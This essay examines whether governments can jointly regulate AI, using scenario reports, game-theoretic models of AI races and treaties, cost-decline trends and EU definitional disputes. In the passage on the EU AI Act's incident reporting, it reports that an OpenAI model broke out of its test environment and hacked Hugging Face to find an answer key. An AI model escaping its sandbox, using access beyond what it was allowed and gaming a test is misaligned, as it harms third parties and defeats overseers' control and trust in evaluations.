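# Can governments jointly regulate a broad class of technologies? What the answer implies for AI futures

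## What would it mean for governments to regulate a broad technology jointly and effectively?

Governments have regulated technologies together for well over a century, from the telegraph to aircraft and nuclear reactors, usually by agreeing on rules that each then applies at home. Artificial intelligence (AI) is unusually hard to regulate this way because it is a family of techniques with uses in almost every industry, and because two rivals, the United States and China, lead its development.

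Much writing about the future of AI takes a view on whether governments can regulate it jointly and effectively, often without defending that view. In *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human ability in every strategically important activity. In Take-Off, one of five futures in the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the same two countries run an arms race and developers put safety second. The delay in *AI 2040* assumes that governments can act together, and the arms race in Take-Off assumes they cannot. Chatham House, a London policy institute, judges binding international coordination on AI difficult, perhaps impossible, under current conditions.

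### Joint, effective, broad

Regulation is joint when two or more governments adopt rules together or deliberately coordinate their separate rules. In air travel, for example, states have agreed common rules for aircraft and crews, and each country's own authority enforces them without an international police force. A deal on AI could work the same way. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, describes a deal in which each country would regulate its own companies and everyone could check what the others were doing. Such a deal need not be multilateral, a term that scholars of international relations often reserve for coordination among three or more states, as *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) does. A pact between only the United States and China would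 therefore still count as joint regulation.

A rule is effective if it has a lasting effect on what states and firms do, compared with what they would have done without it. Compliance alone does not show that a rule is effective. For example, a speed limit of 50 has no effect on a street so crowded that nobody can drive faster than 30, even though every driver obeys it.

A law can also be in force and fail to cover conduct that it should. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report certain incidents to regulators. That duty was tested when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) finds important limits in the duty and warns that similar incidents could go unreported unless regulators interpret the Act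 in light of its purpose.

A broad class of technologies, such as electricity, is a family of techniques with many uses and many makers. A government can order a manufacturer to recall a faulty toaster, but no one could carry out an order to recall electricity. Electricity is also a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads through most of the economy while it keeps improving and getting cheaper. Natorski puts AI in this category, along with the steam engine and the computer. So do Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), although they reject the picture of AI as a potential superintelligence. Technologies this versatile tend to be dual use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. For example, a program that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair its systems or help an army break into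 someone else's.

States usually bind one another by treaty, a written agreement under international law. After signing, each state must often ratify the treaty, which means confirming through its own procedures, commonly a parliamentary vote, that it accepts the obligation. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, considered this route impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term, and expected nonbinding declarations to come first.

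Parties to an agreement also need verification, a way to check that the others comply. For AI, many proposals start from compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Training frontier AI, the most capable at a given time, takes many thousands of advanced chips (Barnett and Scher, 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*), and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can track ideas.

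### A ladder of ambition

People who say that governments "should regulate AI together" may mean very different things, which can be ranked by how much they require of participating states.

1. Sharing information. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, 28 nations agreed to commission a scientific report on the state of the technology.
2. Banning particular uses. The EU AI Act forbids social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or character, and also emotion recognition in workplaces, in all the Union's member states.
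3. Common standards or licences. The G7 group of rich democracies issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, known as the Hiroshima code. That code is voluntary; a licence would go further, since a firm would need permission before it trained or sold a system.
4. A cap on development. The deal in *AI 2040* prohibits "intelligence explosions", in which AI takes over AI research and progress runs away. Research continues at a slower pace, while both countries go on building data centres.
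5. A full ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have drafted a treaty that would stop all research leading towards superintelligence.

Success at a less demanding form of cooperation is weak evidence that governments can manage a more demanding one. A government that helps to pay for a scientific report gives up very little. A government that accepts a cap gives up part of a technology from which it expects wealth and military strength, and it must let its rivals check that it has done so. Demanding agreements also suffer more when a country stays out. A scientific report is still useful if one large country ignores it, but a cap that one leading country ignores could leave the others worse off than no cap, because they have slowed down and their rival has not. A summit declaration therefore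 shows that governments can agree on a text, but it gives little reason to think that they would switch off a data centre.

Defenders of modest agreements can fairly reply that these help governments reach stronger ones. Klein and Patrick expect existing and new institutions to absorb nonbinding norms over time. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want states to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI development, before anybody has agreed to use it. Such preparation could make a later cap much quicker to put in place, but it does not show that governments will want one.

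Likewise, a state's unwillingness to sign a ban is weak evidence that it would refuse to exchange information. The EU AI Act already lets European regulators share what they learn from incident reports with their American counterparts.

Official forecasters consider only the weaker forms of joint regulation. The Government Office for Science scores global cooperation in 2030 on a scale from one to five, whose ends mark the extremes it finds plausible. At five, nations agree on shared standards for governing AI, but strategic competition and the militarisation of AI persist. A cap or a ban would go beyond the top of the scale.

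### Six families of AI future

Scenario reports usually sort AI futures by something other than regulation. *Advanced AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, for example, sorts them by how fast AI progresses and whether one dominant actor or many develop it. This suits many purposes, but it can hide what a scenario assumes about governments. Sorting futures by the regulation each one assumes gives six families.

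1. In an unrestrained race, firms and governments build the most capable AI they can as fast as they can, and no joint rule slows them down. Take-Off is a clear example, with China close behind the United States and each afraid to pause.
2. In a patchwork of national rules, every government regulates AI at home in its own way, as the EU, China, the United States and India were starting to do when Klein and Patrick compared them. Firms adapt to each market, and nothing limits what the world as a whole develops.
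3. With joint rules on particular uses, governments forbid some applications together or set standards for them, and leave general progress alone. Augmented Growth, another of the Government Office for Science scenarios, comes close: allies share safety standards, although they find it hard to confirm that other nations keep to them.
4. Under a cap agreed by the few leading powers, the states able to build the most advanced systems limit how far or how fast they go, and check on one another. *AI 2040* starts with such a deal between the United States and China, then extends it to every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain.
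5. A worldwide regime binds nearly all states, including those with no advanced AI industry, so that developers cannot escape it by moving. Barnett and Scher favour a future of this sort, a global halt on frontier AI until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophe.
6. Where one dominant state imposes control, it wins the race and then decides what everybody else may build. Barnett and Scher call the American version a US National Project, and they reject it as unacceptably dangerous.

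The race and dominant-state scenarios assume that governments fail to agree on a cap, while the leaders' cap and worldwide regime scenarios assume that they succeed. Joint rules on particular uses require governments to succeed on the lower rungs of the ladder but not on the higher ones. The second condition is easy to overlook because people tend to describe this scenario simply as cooperation.

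The patchwork is harder to interpret, because governments may end up with it either after talks collapse or because they never saw a need for talks. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is compatible with the second explanation, because if AI resembles electricity or the internet, the world can do without a global cap and not having one isn't a failure.

The families are not sharply separate either, since one might lead to another. A cap among a few leaders might have to grow into a worldwide regime as more countries learn to build what the cap forbids, and the economist Robin Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias' *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* (2026) that even rules for only the most powerful systems would in effect require a world government. Dominance by one side might lead back to joint rules. *2028 AI leadership* (2026), by the American AI developer Anthropic, contrasts a world where democracies set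 the rules for AI with one where authoritarian regimes do, and holds that the prospects for engaging China on safety are best in the first. A critic would answer that the effort to get ahead makes the other side unwilling to talk.

Barnett and Scher describe one future that doesn't fit anywhere on the list. In their Threat of Sabotage scenario, AI advances slowly because rival states threaten to sabotage each other's projects. The states have not agreed to anything, though the result might look much like a cap from outside. The arrangement is stable only while each side can monitor the other's projects and is able to sabotage them.

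### Possible, likely and desirable

Disputes about joint regulation often confuse whether it is possible, likely or desirable, though each question needs different evidence. It is possible if governments that wanted a rule could write one that works and check that others follow it, which depends on technique and institutions. It is likely if enough governments will want it in time and for long enough, which depends on interests and politics. Whether it is desirable depends on what the rule would prevent and what people would give up for it.

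Scher and colleagues answer each separately. They believe their draft treaty would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if states adopted it today, though advances in AI could weaken it. They say the political will for it does not yet exist, but they still want it. In the fuller 2025 text of the same title, they concede that verification could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they judge a race to superintelligence to be worse. A reader could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

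Other writing on the subject makes the questions easier to confuse. *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (Wolf, 2026) argues that a pact between the United States and China would make everyone feel more secure. That is a reason to want a pact, and perhaps a motive for signing one, but it doesn't show that the two countries will sign, because countries can fail to reach an agreement that would benefit them all. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that President Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology.

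The opposite mistake is to call joint regulation impossible when governments just don't want to do it yet. Chatham House describes cooperation on AI as "near impossible". Some of the barriers it names are technical, such as regulators' lack of computing power and expertise. Many others exist because governments are unwilling. The United States sees no reason to constrain its own industry, and China will not open its companies' models to outside inspectors. Chatham House itself expects that a crisis could change the calculation. Its verdict is therefore best read as a judgement about how likely cooperation is now, which a serious accident could overturn even without better inspection technology.

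Thoughtful people disagree about whether joint regulation is desirable, even when they agree on most of the facts. The AI Futures Project presents its slowdown as "a recommendation, not a prediction". The essay *Radical Optionality* (2026) recommends that governments avoid overregulating for now and build the capacity to regulate competently later if the need becomes clear. Past treaties and acts of restraint are evidence of what governments can do together and how often they do it, but they cannot settle this disagreement, which depends on how dangerous AI is and how much good people would forgo by waiting.

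## Why might governments that share a fear still fail to act together?

Two governments can agree that a technology is dangerous and that both would be safer if neither advanced it, and still both advance it. No higher authority enforces their promises, so each must weigh what it could gain by cheating against what it would lose if the other cheated. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes two versions of this problem, which call for different remedies.

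### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) put the case for an AI race into numbers before arguing against it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as able as the most competent people in every kind of thinking.) If neither of two rival countries races, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 0, so both countries race and get 2 when they could have had 3. Trust doesn't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because a country that is certain its rival will hold back still does better by racing.

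The stag hunt is named after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either can catch a hare alone. The first game becomes a stag hunt if the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because a rushed system might ruin the country that built it.

| Payoff to a government that... | if its rival holds back | if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| holds back (both games) | 3 | 0 |
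| races, in the prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 2 |
| races, in the stag hunt | 2 | 2 |

In the stag hunt, each government does best by doing what its rival does, so both holding back and both racing can last. With these numbers, which are arbitrary except for their order, a government should hold back only if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is above two in three.

In a stag hunt, reassurance such as talks, visible restraint or inspections may be enough to get governments to cooperate, but in a prisoner's dilemma a treaty has to change the payoffs, usually by penalising cheating. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) recounts that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms build-ups both ways.

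*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI is a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that slows down to add safety therefore falls behind immediately, while the danger from a badly controlled system comes later. But the formula has no term for a disaster that harms both sides, so the conclusion largely follows from how the paper defines security.

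*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes such a disaster in its model of two states, which each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of what it built. A state that pauses is slower but may still build superintelligence first, and safely. The outcome depends on how bad a loss of control would be, how much the winner gains over the loser, how far ahead the leading state is, and how uncertain the technology is.

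Roussel and colleagues' formulas show when two equally capable states would pause in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty. A mutual pause can last once losing control would be about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Below that ratio, both states race. A state would pause while its rival raced only if the ratio were above about 8.9. Between these thresholds the states are in a stag hunt, where each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. If the loser keeps some of the benefits, so that the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the lower threshold drops to about 0.8. In an unequal contest, the leader may be willing to pause while the laggard sees an opportunity to win and races.

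### How many states will hold together?

With more than two states, each can also hope that the others will restrain themselves so that it doesn't have to. The economist Scott Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, worked out how large a treaty can grow before this hope leads members to leave. In his model, each of N states can restrain itself at a cost c, and its restraint gives every state, including itself, a benefit b. Since b is smaller than c, no state restrains itself alone, but if N times b is larger than c, all of them gain when all restrain themselves. The treaty must be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

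Suppose there are 100 states (N = 100), and each one that holds back gives every state, itself included, 1 unit of benefit (b = 1) but loses 3.5 units itself (c = 3.5). If every state held back, each would get 100 − 3.5 = 96.5. If only three held back, each would lose 0.5 (3 − 3.5), but if four did, each would gain 0.5. Those four form a stable group, because if one left, the other three would lose by holding back and would stop, and the state that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. A fifth state has no reason to join, because the four would continue without it, and it gets 4 by staying out and only 1.5 by joining. So 4 states hold back, 96 free-ride, and the world gets 386 of the 9,650 units of net benefit it could have had, or 4 percent.

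The stable coalition has c/b members, rounded up to a whole number. (If c/b is already a whole number, a group of that size only breaks even, and Barrett requires one more member.) The size doesn't depend on N, so if there were 900 more states, still only four would hold back.

With two states, b = 1 and c = 1.5, both stay in the treaty. Each gets 0.5 under it, and each knows that if it leaves, the other will too and both will get 0. This is encouraging for AI as long as the United States and China are the only countries whose restraint matters. If falling costs let ten or twenty countries build dangerous systems, a pact between those two will cover less and less of the problem.

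Barrett also concludes from the model that the international system sustains the least cooperation where there is most to gain from it. If b is still 1 but restraint costs 149, a treaty can hold 150 states together, but each gains only 1. In the earlier example, each state stood to gain 96.5 from full cooperation, but only four cooperated. This is because a treaty holds only while its members would really abandon it if one of them left. When restraint costs little and is very valuable, the remaining members are better off carrying on, and everyone knows it, so a state can leave safely.

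Governments deal with one another repeatedly, so they can later punish a state that cheats. Dasdan notes that restraint can last in repeated games if the players are patient enough and can detect and punish cheating well enough. Barrett objects that the harshest punishment, ending cooperation for good, also hurts the states that carry it out, so they would soon want to forgive and start again. Once he rules out such threats, the largest treaty that can keep all its members is the same size as it would be without repetition. Repetition may help even less with AI, because if the first state to reach superintelligence wins outright, there is no later round in which to punish it.

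### What a penalty changes

In the example with 100 states, a state that joins gives up 3.5 and gains 1, a net loss of 2.5. If members penalise outsiders by more than 2.5, joining becomes the better choice however many states have already joined, and all 100 can hold back. The ozone treaty of 1987 banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, and the threat of that ban was enough to persuade countries to join.

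It is difficult to make a threat of punishment believable. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, observes that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe. He contrasts the World Trade Organization with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. When the United States kept steel tariffs that broke World Trade Organization rules, the European Union prepared tariffs on products such as Florida citrus, and President Bush lifted the American tariffs in December 2003, before the European ones took effect. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emissions limit was supposed to make deeper cuts in the next period, but it had to impose that penalty on itself and could bargain for a looser limit first.

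A few states can't make a penalty work either. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) finds that linking trade to a shared global good produces, at best, a coordination game, in which joining makes sense only if enough others join. For AI, the obvious targets would be the United States and China, and a coalition that cut off trade with either would hurt itself badly.

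The arithmetic makes the strong assumptions that states are identical, that each restrains itself fully or not at all, that everyone can see what the others do, and that every additional restrained state adds the same benefit. Most of these do not hold for AI. American restraint matters far more than Luxembourg's. Each additional state may not add the same benefit either, because if one uncontrolled system could ruin everybody, restraint by nine states does little good while a tenth continues.

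That last difference could be good news. Barrett (2012), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, finds that when avoiding a catastrophe is worth enough to states, their problem becomes one of coordination, much like a stag hunt. But there are many states, and every one of them has to cooperate. If a government is 95 percent confident that each of ten others will hold back, and thinks they decide independently, it still faces about a 40 percent chance that at least one will race. So the number of capable actors matters in this version too, because each government has to trust all the others.

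### Trading safety for speed

Developers can also stay in a race and take less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

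Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, its own included. If a team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and more enmity both push safety down. A larger μ pushes it up, because cutting corners gains little when skill decides the race.

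For μ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Halving the enmity lowers the risk in every row where there is any, and going from two teams to five generally raises it. But extra teams lower the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. At μ = 10 and enmity 1, the risk falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

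Surprisingly, knowing how close rivals are makes a race more dangerous. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front, which it would have no particular reason to do if it knew nothing about its rivals' progress. Taken at face value, this counts against the openness that most proposals for joint regulation depend on.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches the opposite result in a model where two firms can keep adjusting their speed. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and disaster becomes possible once the most capable system outpaces that research. If firms can hide their progress for a while, mutual restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The teams in the 2013 model choose once, so they can use information only to decide how recklessly to run. A treaty is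 meant to let governments respond to each other's moves, as the firms in the 2026 model can, so that model is the better guide to whether monitoring would help a treaty.

### A race the winner can lose

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) objects to calling AI an arms race at all. In her simple arms race, a player loses 1 by building weapons, and a player with more weapons than the other takes 10 from it. Building is better whatever the other player does. She then supposes that if either player builds, there is a 50 percent chance that everybody is destroyed, which counts as a loss of 10 each. A player that builds alone now expects −1, but gets 0 if both hold back. If both build, each expects −6, which is still better than the −10 from holding back while the other builds. Each player therefore does best by copying the other, as in a stag hunt.

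The result depends on the chance of destruction. With Grace's payoffs, building is always the better choice below 45 percent and never the better choice above 90 percent. Between those figures, the game is a stag hunt. Few people put the danger as high as 45 percent, and Grace reports that the median AI researcher in surveys gave human extinction a 5 to 10 percent chance. But her figure for the loss from destruction is tiny, as she acknowledges. If the loss is 100 instead of 10, the stag hunt begins at about 8 percent. Fudenberg and Koh find the same three zones with a quite different model. Only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low, both racing and restraint are stable in a middle range, and only restraint is stable when the risk is high. The firms in their model care only about lost profits, so restraint there doesn't require concern for humanity.

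Some of Grace's friends argue that even slight hope justifies racing, because a rival would shape the future less wisely or by worse values. She replies with a model in which the rival puts all its effort into speed and uncontrolled AI carries only a 7 percent chance of doom. The other player still does best by working only on safety, because half of that work also makes the rival's system safer. The argument would be much weaker if rivals ignored each other's safety research. Grace claims only that it is far from obvious that racing is worthwhile.

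A sceptic can accept all of this and still expect a race, because leaders act on the payoffs they believe they face. Roussel and colleagues agree but argue that these beliefs are changing, citing polls, scientists' warnings, Britain's 2023 summit and the safety institutes that followed. These show that concern has spread, but they required little sacrifice from governments. In its AI Action Plan, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, the American government calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race.

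According to Fudenberg and Koh, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, all backed slowing frontier development in September 2026 so that safety work could catch up. Their support is telling because they stand to gain most from winning. But they run American companies, and in a stag hunt each side benefits from cooperating only if the other cooperates too. Washington and Beijing must each believe that the danger is real and that the other believes it too.

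### Pressure at home and laxer rules abroad

A government that wants an international agreement also needs to win support for it at home. The costs of restraint fall on a few firms that know exactly what they would lose, while the benefits are spread over everybody. Elections make this harder. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American administration competes for power on a four-year cycle, and its short-term choices can conflict with the country's long-term interest.

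Firms have often cited foreign competition as an argument against domestic rules. *Regulate or Compete?*, a Navigating AI Risks newsletter from the early ChatGPT period, collected examples. Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that American companies had to be free to innovate in areas like facial recognition or they would fall behind Chinese ones, and a trade association whose members included Google and Amazon used the same reasoning against antitrust bills. The newsletter replied that the American lead was large enough to allow for safeguards, and that China was itself placing strict rules on its AI companies. The first point becomes weaker if the American lead shrinks.

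Firms may favor regulation when they have helped write the rules and smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. For this reason, some critics see plans to slow frontier AI development as protection for the companies already at the frontier. Industry support can therefore make a treaty easier to pass but less useful.

Another obstacle is regulatory arbitrage, the practice of moving an activity to wherever the rules are loosest. Climate policy has the same problem. If only some countries cut emissions, Barrett explains, carbon-intensive industries shift to the others, whose emissions rise. Fear of this shift also leads countries to weaken treaties. After the United States refused to ratify Kyoto, Canada and Japan joined only after securing easier terms, which made the treaty less effective.

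Arbitrage makes staying out more attractive, which raises the penalty needed to bring outsiders in. If each outsider in the example with 100 states also attracted business worth 1, the penalty would have to exceed 3.5 instead of 2.5. Governments could reduce the problem by adopting the same rules, but they want different things from AI, and uniform rules mean giving up some of them. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) expects this tension to push like-minded countries into clubs with common rules. A club stops its members from undercutting one another, but it can't stop a developer from moving to a country outside the club unless it controls something the developer needs wherever it goes.

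## Why is a broad class of technologies harder to regulate than a single product?

Advanced chips are the obvious target for a group of governments regulating AI together, but rules that at first cover only chips and a handful of companies may expand. In September 2026, Robin Hanson argued that rules on powerful AI would have to cover more and more of the world's computers and would eventually require something like a world government.

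### Hanson's argument

Most advocates of AI regulation would restrict only the few companies now at the frontier. Because these companies are American and Chinese, some advocates think a treaty between the two countries would be enough. Hanson expects that such a treaty would soon cover too little.

He starts from the claim that no natural line separates AI from other software. A law could target the particular structure that today's most advanced systems share, but engineers may find many other ways to build powerful systems. It could instead target AI's power to help people do things, which is what makes AI matter, but then it might cover most software.

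Falling costs also make AI harder to regulate. Hanson estimates that the cost of answering a fixed set of hard questions with AI has fallen roughly tenfold a year over the past four years, with a range from threefold to thirtyfold. As a result, more countries, firms and other organisations can afford powerful AI each year.

A rule that applies above a fixed level of capability must therefore cover more actors and more hardware each year just to stay as strict. Inspectors might begin with specialised chips and large data centres, but other kinds of computer would soon be able to do the same work. Hanson sees no obvious point where this expansion would stop, and he adds that regulatory agencies tend to widen their scope even when technology and public opinion don't change.

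Once many countries can build the systems, a rule has to bind all of them, including those that don't want it. Governments have so far given global regulators little more power than to criticize or encourage, so regulating AI this way would require a big exception. Hanson grants that a serious enough danger could justify even an unreliable and damaging remedy.

The speed of all this depends heavily on the rate. Suppose that a dangerous capability costs $1 billion today.

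| Yearly fall in cost | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | $333 million | $111 million | $37 million | 6.3 years |
| Tenfold | $100 million | $10 million | $1 million | 3 years |
| Thirtyfold | $33 million | $1.1 million | $37,000 | 2 years |

Only governments and very large companies can spend $1 billion on one capability, but a great many firms and universities can spend $1 million.

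### Is training getting cheaper too?

Hanson's figure measures the cost of getting answers from AI, not the cost of training it. Most proposals for a cap would restrict training, so his argument against them holds only if training also becomes cheaper.

Other measurements of the cost of answers broadly agree with him. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the cost of running models on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. On the science test, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest, so the newest capabilities, which would be a treaty's main concern, may also spread fastest. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) finds that cheap models now match the flagship models of three months earlier on most tests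 of professional work.

Anson Ho's best guess is that the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability falls about tenfold a year, and he gives 80 percent odds that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. He made this estimate in February 2026 in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

AI chips are also improving, with performance per dollar rising 49 percent a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If computing makes up most of the cost of training, this trend and Ho's best guess together cut that cost about fifteenfold a year. A training run that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $300,000 in three years. It would cost about $38 million at the bottom of Ho's range, close to Hanson's slowest case, and about $2,400 at the top, though the top figure mainly reflects how uncertain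 the data are.

Other estimates of algorithmic progress vary just as widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites several of about three- or fourfold a year, while *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates 60-fold. Even the low estimates support the direction of Hanson's argument, although they imply that governments have more time.

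However, all these estimates come from a period when nobody stopped the leading developers from training larger models. Ho suspects that much of the saving comes from better training data, some of which larger models generate, and from techniques that save more in larger training runs. DistilBERT, a small model that learned by imitating a larger one, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities for about 3 percent of the computing power. A cap on the largest training runs would leave developers without new, larger models to imitate, so it would probably slow the fall in costs that Hanson expects to make such a cap ineffective. Costs would still fall because developers could learn from existing models and improve their data.

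### Where does AI end and other software begin?

Defining what a rule should cover is a problem for regulators even before costs change. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes two ways to get the scope wrong. An under-inclusive rule misses some systems that pose significant risks, and an over-inclusive rule covers systems that don't.

The European Union has tried to avoid both errors. The first draft of its AI Act listed the techniques that counted as AI, and critics objected that the list would cover many conventional programs. The final text defines AI mainly by its ability to "infer" from its inputs how to produce an output. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) shows that it is still unclear which systems meet this definition. Lenders often score applicants with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the chance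 of default from facts such as income and late payments. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use of AI, but it is uncertain whether a system that uses logistic regression counts as AI under the Act.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) mention logistic regression in a passage about systems that fall outside the definition. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties replied in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the passage concerns only the optimisation of other systems, and that a program that uses logistic regression to make decisions about people falls within the definition. The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision. The United States and China have no common court to settle such a dispute.

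Governments also use different kinds of definition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts definitions of general-purpose AI by whether they rely on a written description, a numerical threshold, an official designation, how people use the system or what kind of content it produces. Two governments that both promise to regulate general-purpose AI could therefore end up regulating different systems.

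Governments have chosen different numerical thresholds, even though a number looks more precise. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) compares the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations used in training, with the EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. A bill that California's governor vetoed used a training cost of $100 million. Ho's best guess is that the tenfold gap between the American and European figures equals one year of progress.

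A definition can be vague at the edges and still be useful if few duties depend on it. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, so wrongly classifying a spreadsheet tool as AI would usually have little effect. Hanson's worry applies more strongly to a cap or a ban, where inclusion could force a developer to stop.

### More to lose, and less time to decide

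When governments ban a single product, people can often find a substitute. Limits on a broad technology can hold back many industries at once, including some that have not yet found a use for it. In terms of Barrett's model, countries give up more when they limit a broad technology, so they are more tempted to stay out of a treaty.

A broad class of technologies also involves more regulators than a single product. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) reports legal scholar Gary Marchant's view that AI could affect virtually every industry and country, and that existing agencies lack the expertise and resources to govern it. Canada couldn't pass its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, partly because of disputes about definitions.

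Law tends to fall behind technology, which scholars call the pacing problem. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Marchant argues that technologies are developing faster while legislatures, regulators and courts are, if anything, slowing down, leaving some problems under obsolete rules and others with no meaningful rules. Negotiating and ratifying a treaty adds further delay. If that took three years and the cost of a capability fell tenfold each year, a rule written for $1 billion projects would take effect when the same capability cost $1 million.

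Governments could act earlier, but then they would know less. David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980, and Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is young, people can control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". Breadth makes both problems worse. Early on, nobody can foresee the harms of uses that nobody has tried, and later, firms in many industries depend on the technology and will resist changes to it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after its wide release.

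Hanson observes that regulation works best against concrete harms that people have already seen, and in fairly stable settings. This is a reason to wait, but under Collingridge's dilemma, waiting may make a technology harder to control. Collingridge advised keeping options open and preferring technologies whose mistakes people can correct. One government can follow this advice more easily than a group of rivals can, because each rival may see an open option as a chance for another to get ahead.

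### Thierer's case against global control

Adam Thierer reached a conclusion similar to Hanson's three years earlier, but he put more weight on lost benefits and national rivalry. Thierer (2023) calls control through a worldwide regulator "both unwise and unlikely to work" in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets.

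He thinks joint regulation is unlikely to work because no major power will give up a capability that its adversaries are developing. Governments would also have to agree on which harms matter most, and even experts disagree about that. He also argues that AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons because its main ingredients, data and computing power, are easy to obtain and have many legitimate uses, unlike uranium and centrifuges.

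Thierer thinks global limits on a broad class of technologies are unwise because requiring permission before innovation raises prices, reduces jobs and prevents people from learning by experiment, and these harms are hard to see. He also argues that new technology is often the best remedy for the dangers of older technology, and that trying to enforce global limits could cause conflict between countries. He would instead have governments talk constantly, develop informal norms and make agreements against particular malicious uses, while the United States keeps pace with its rivals.

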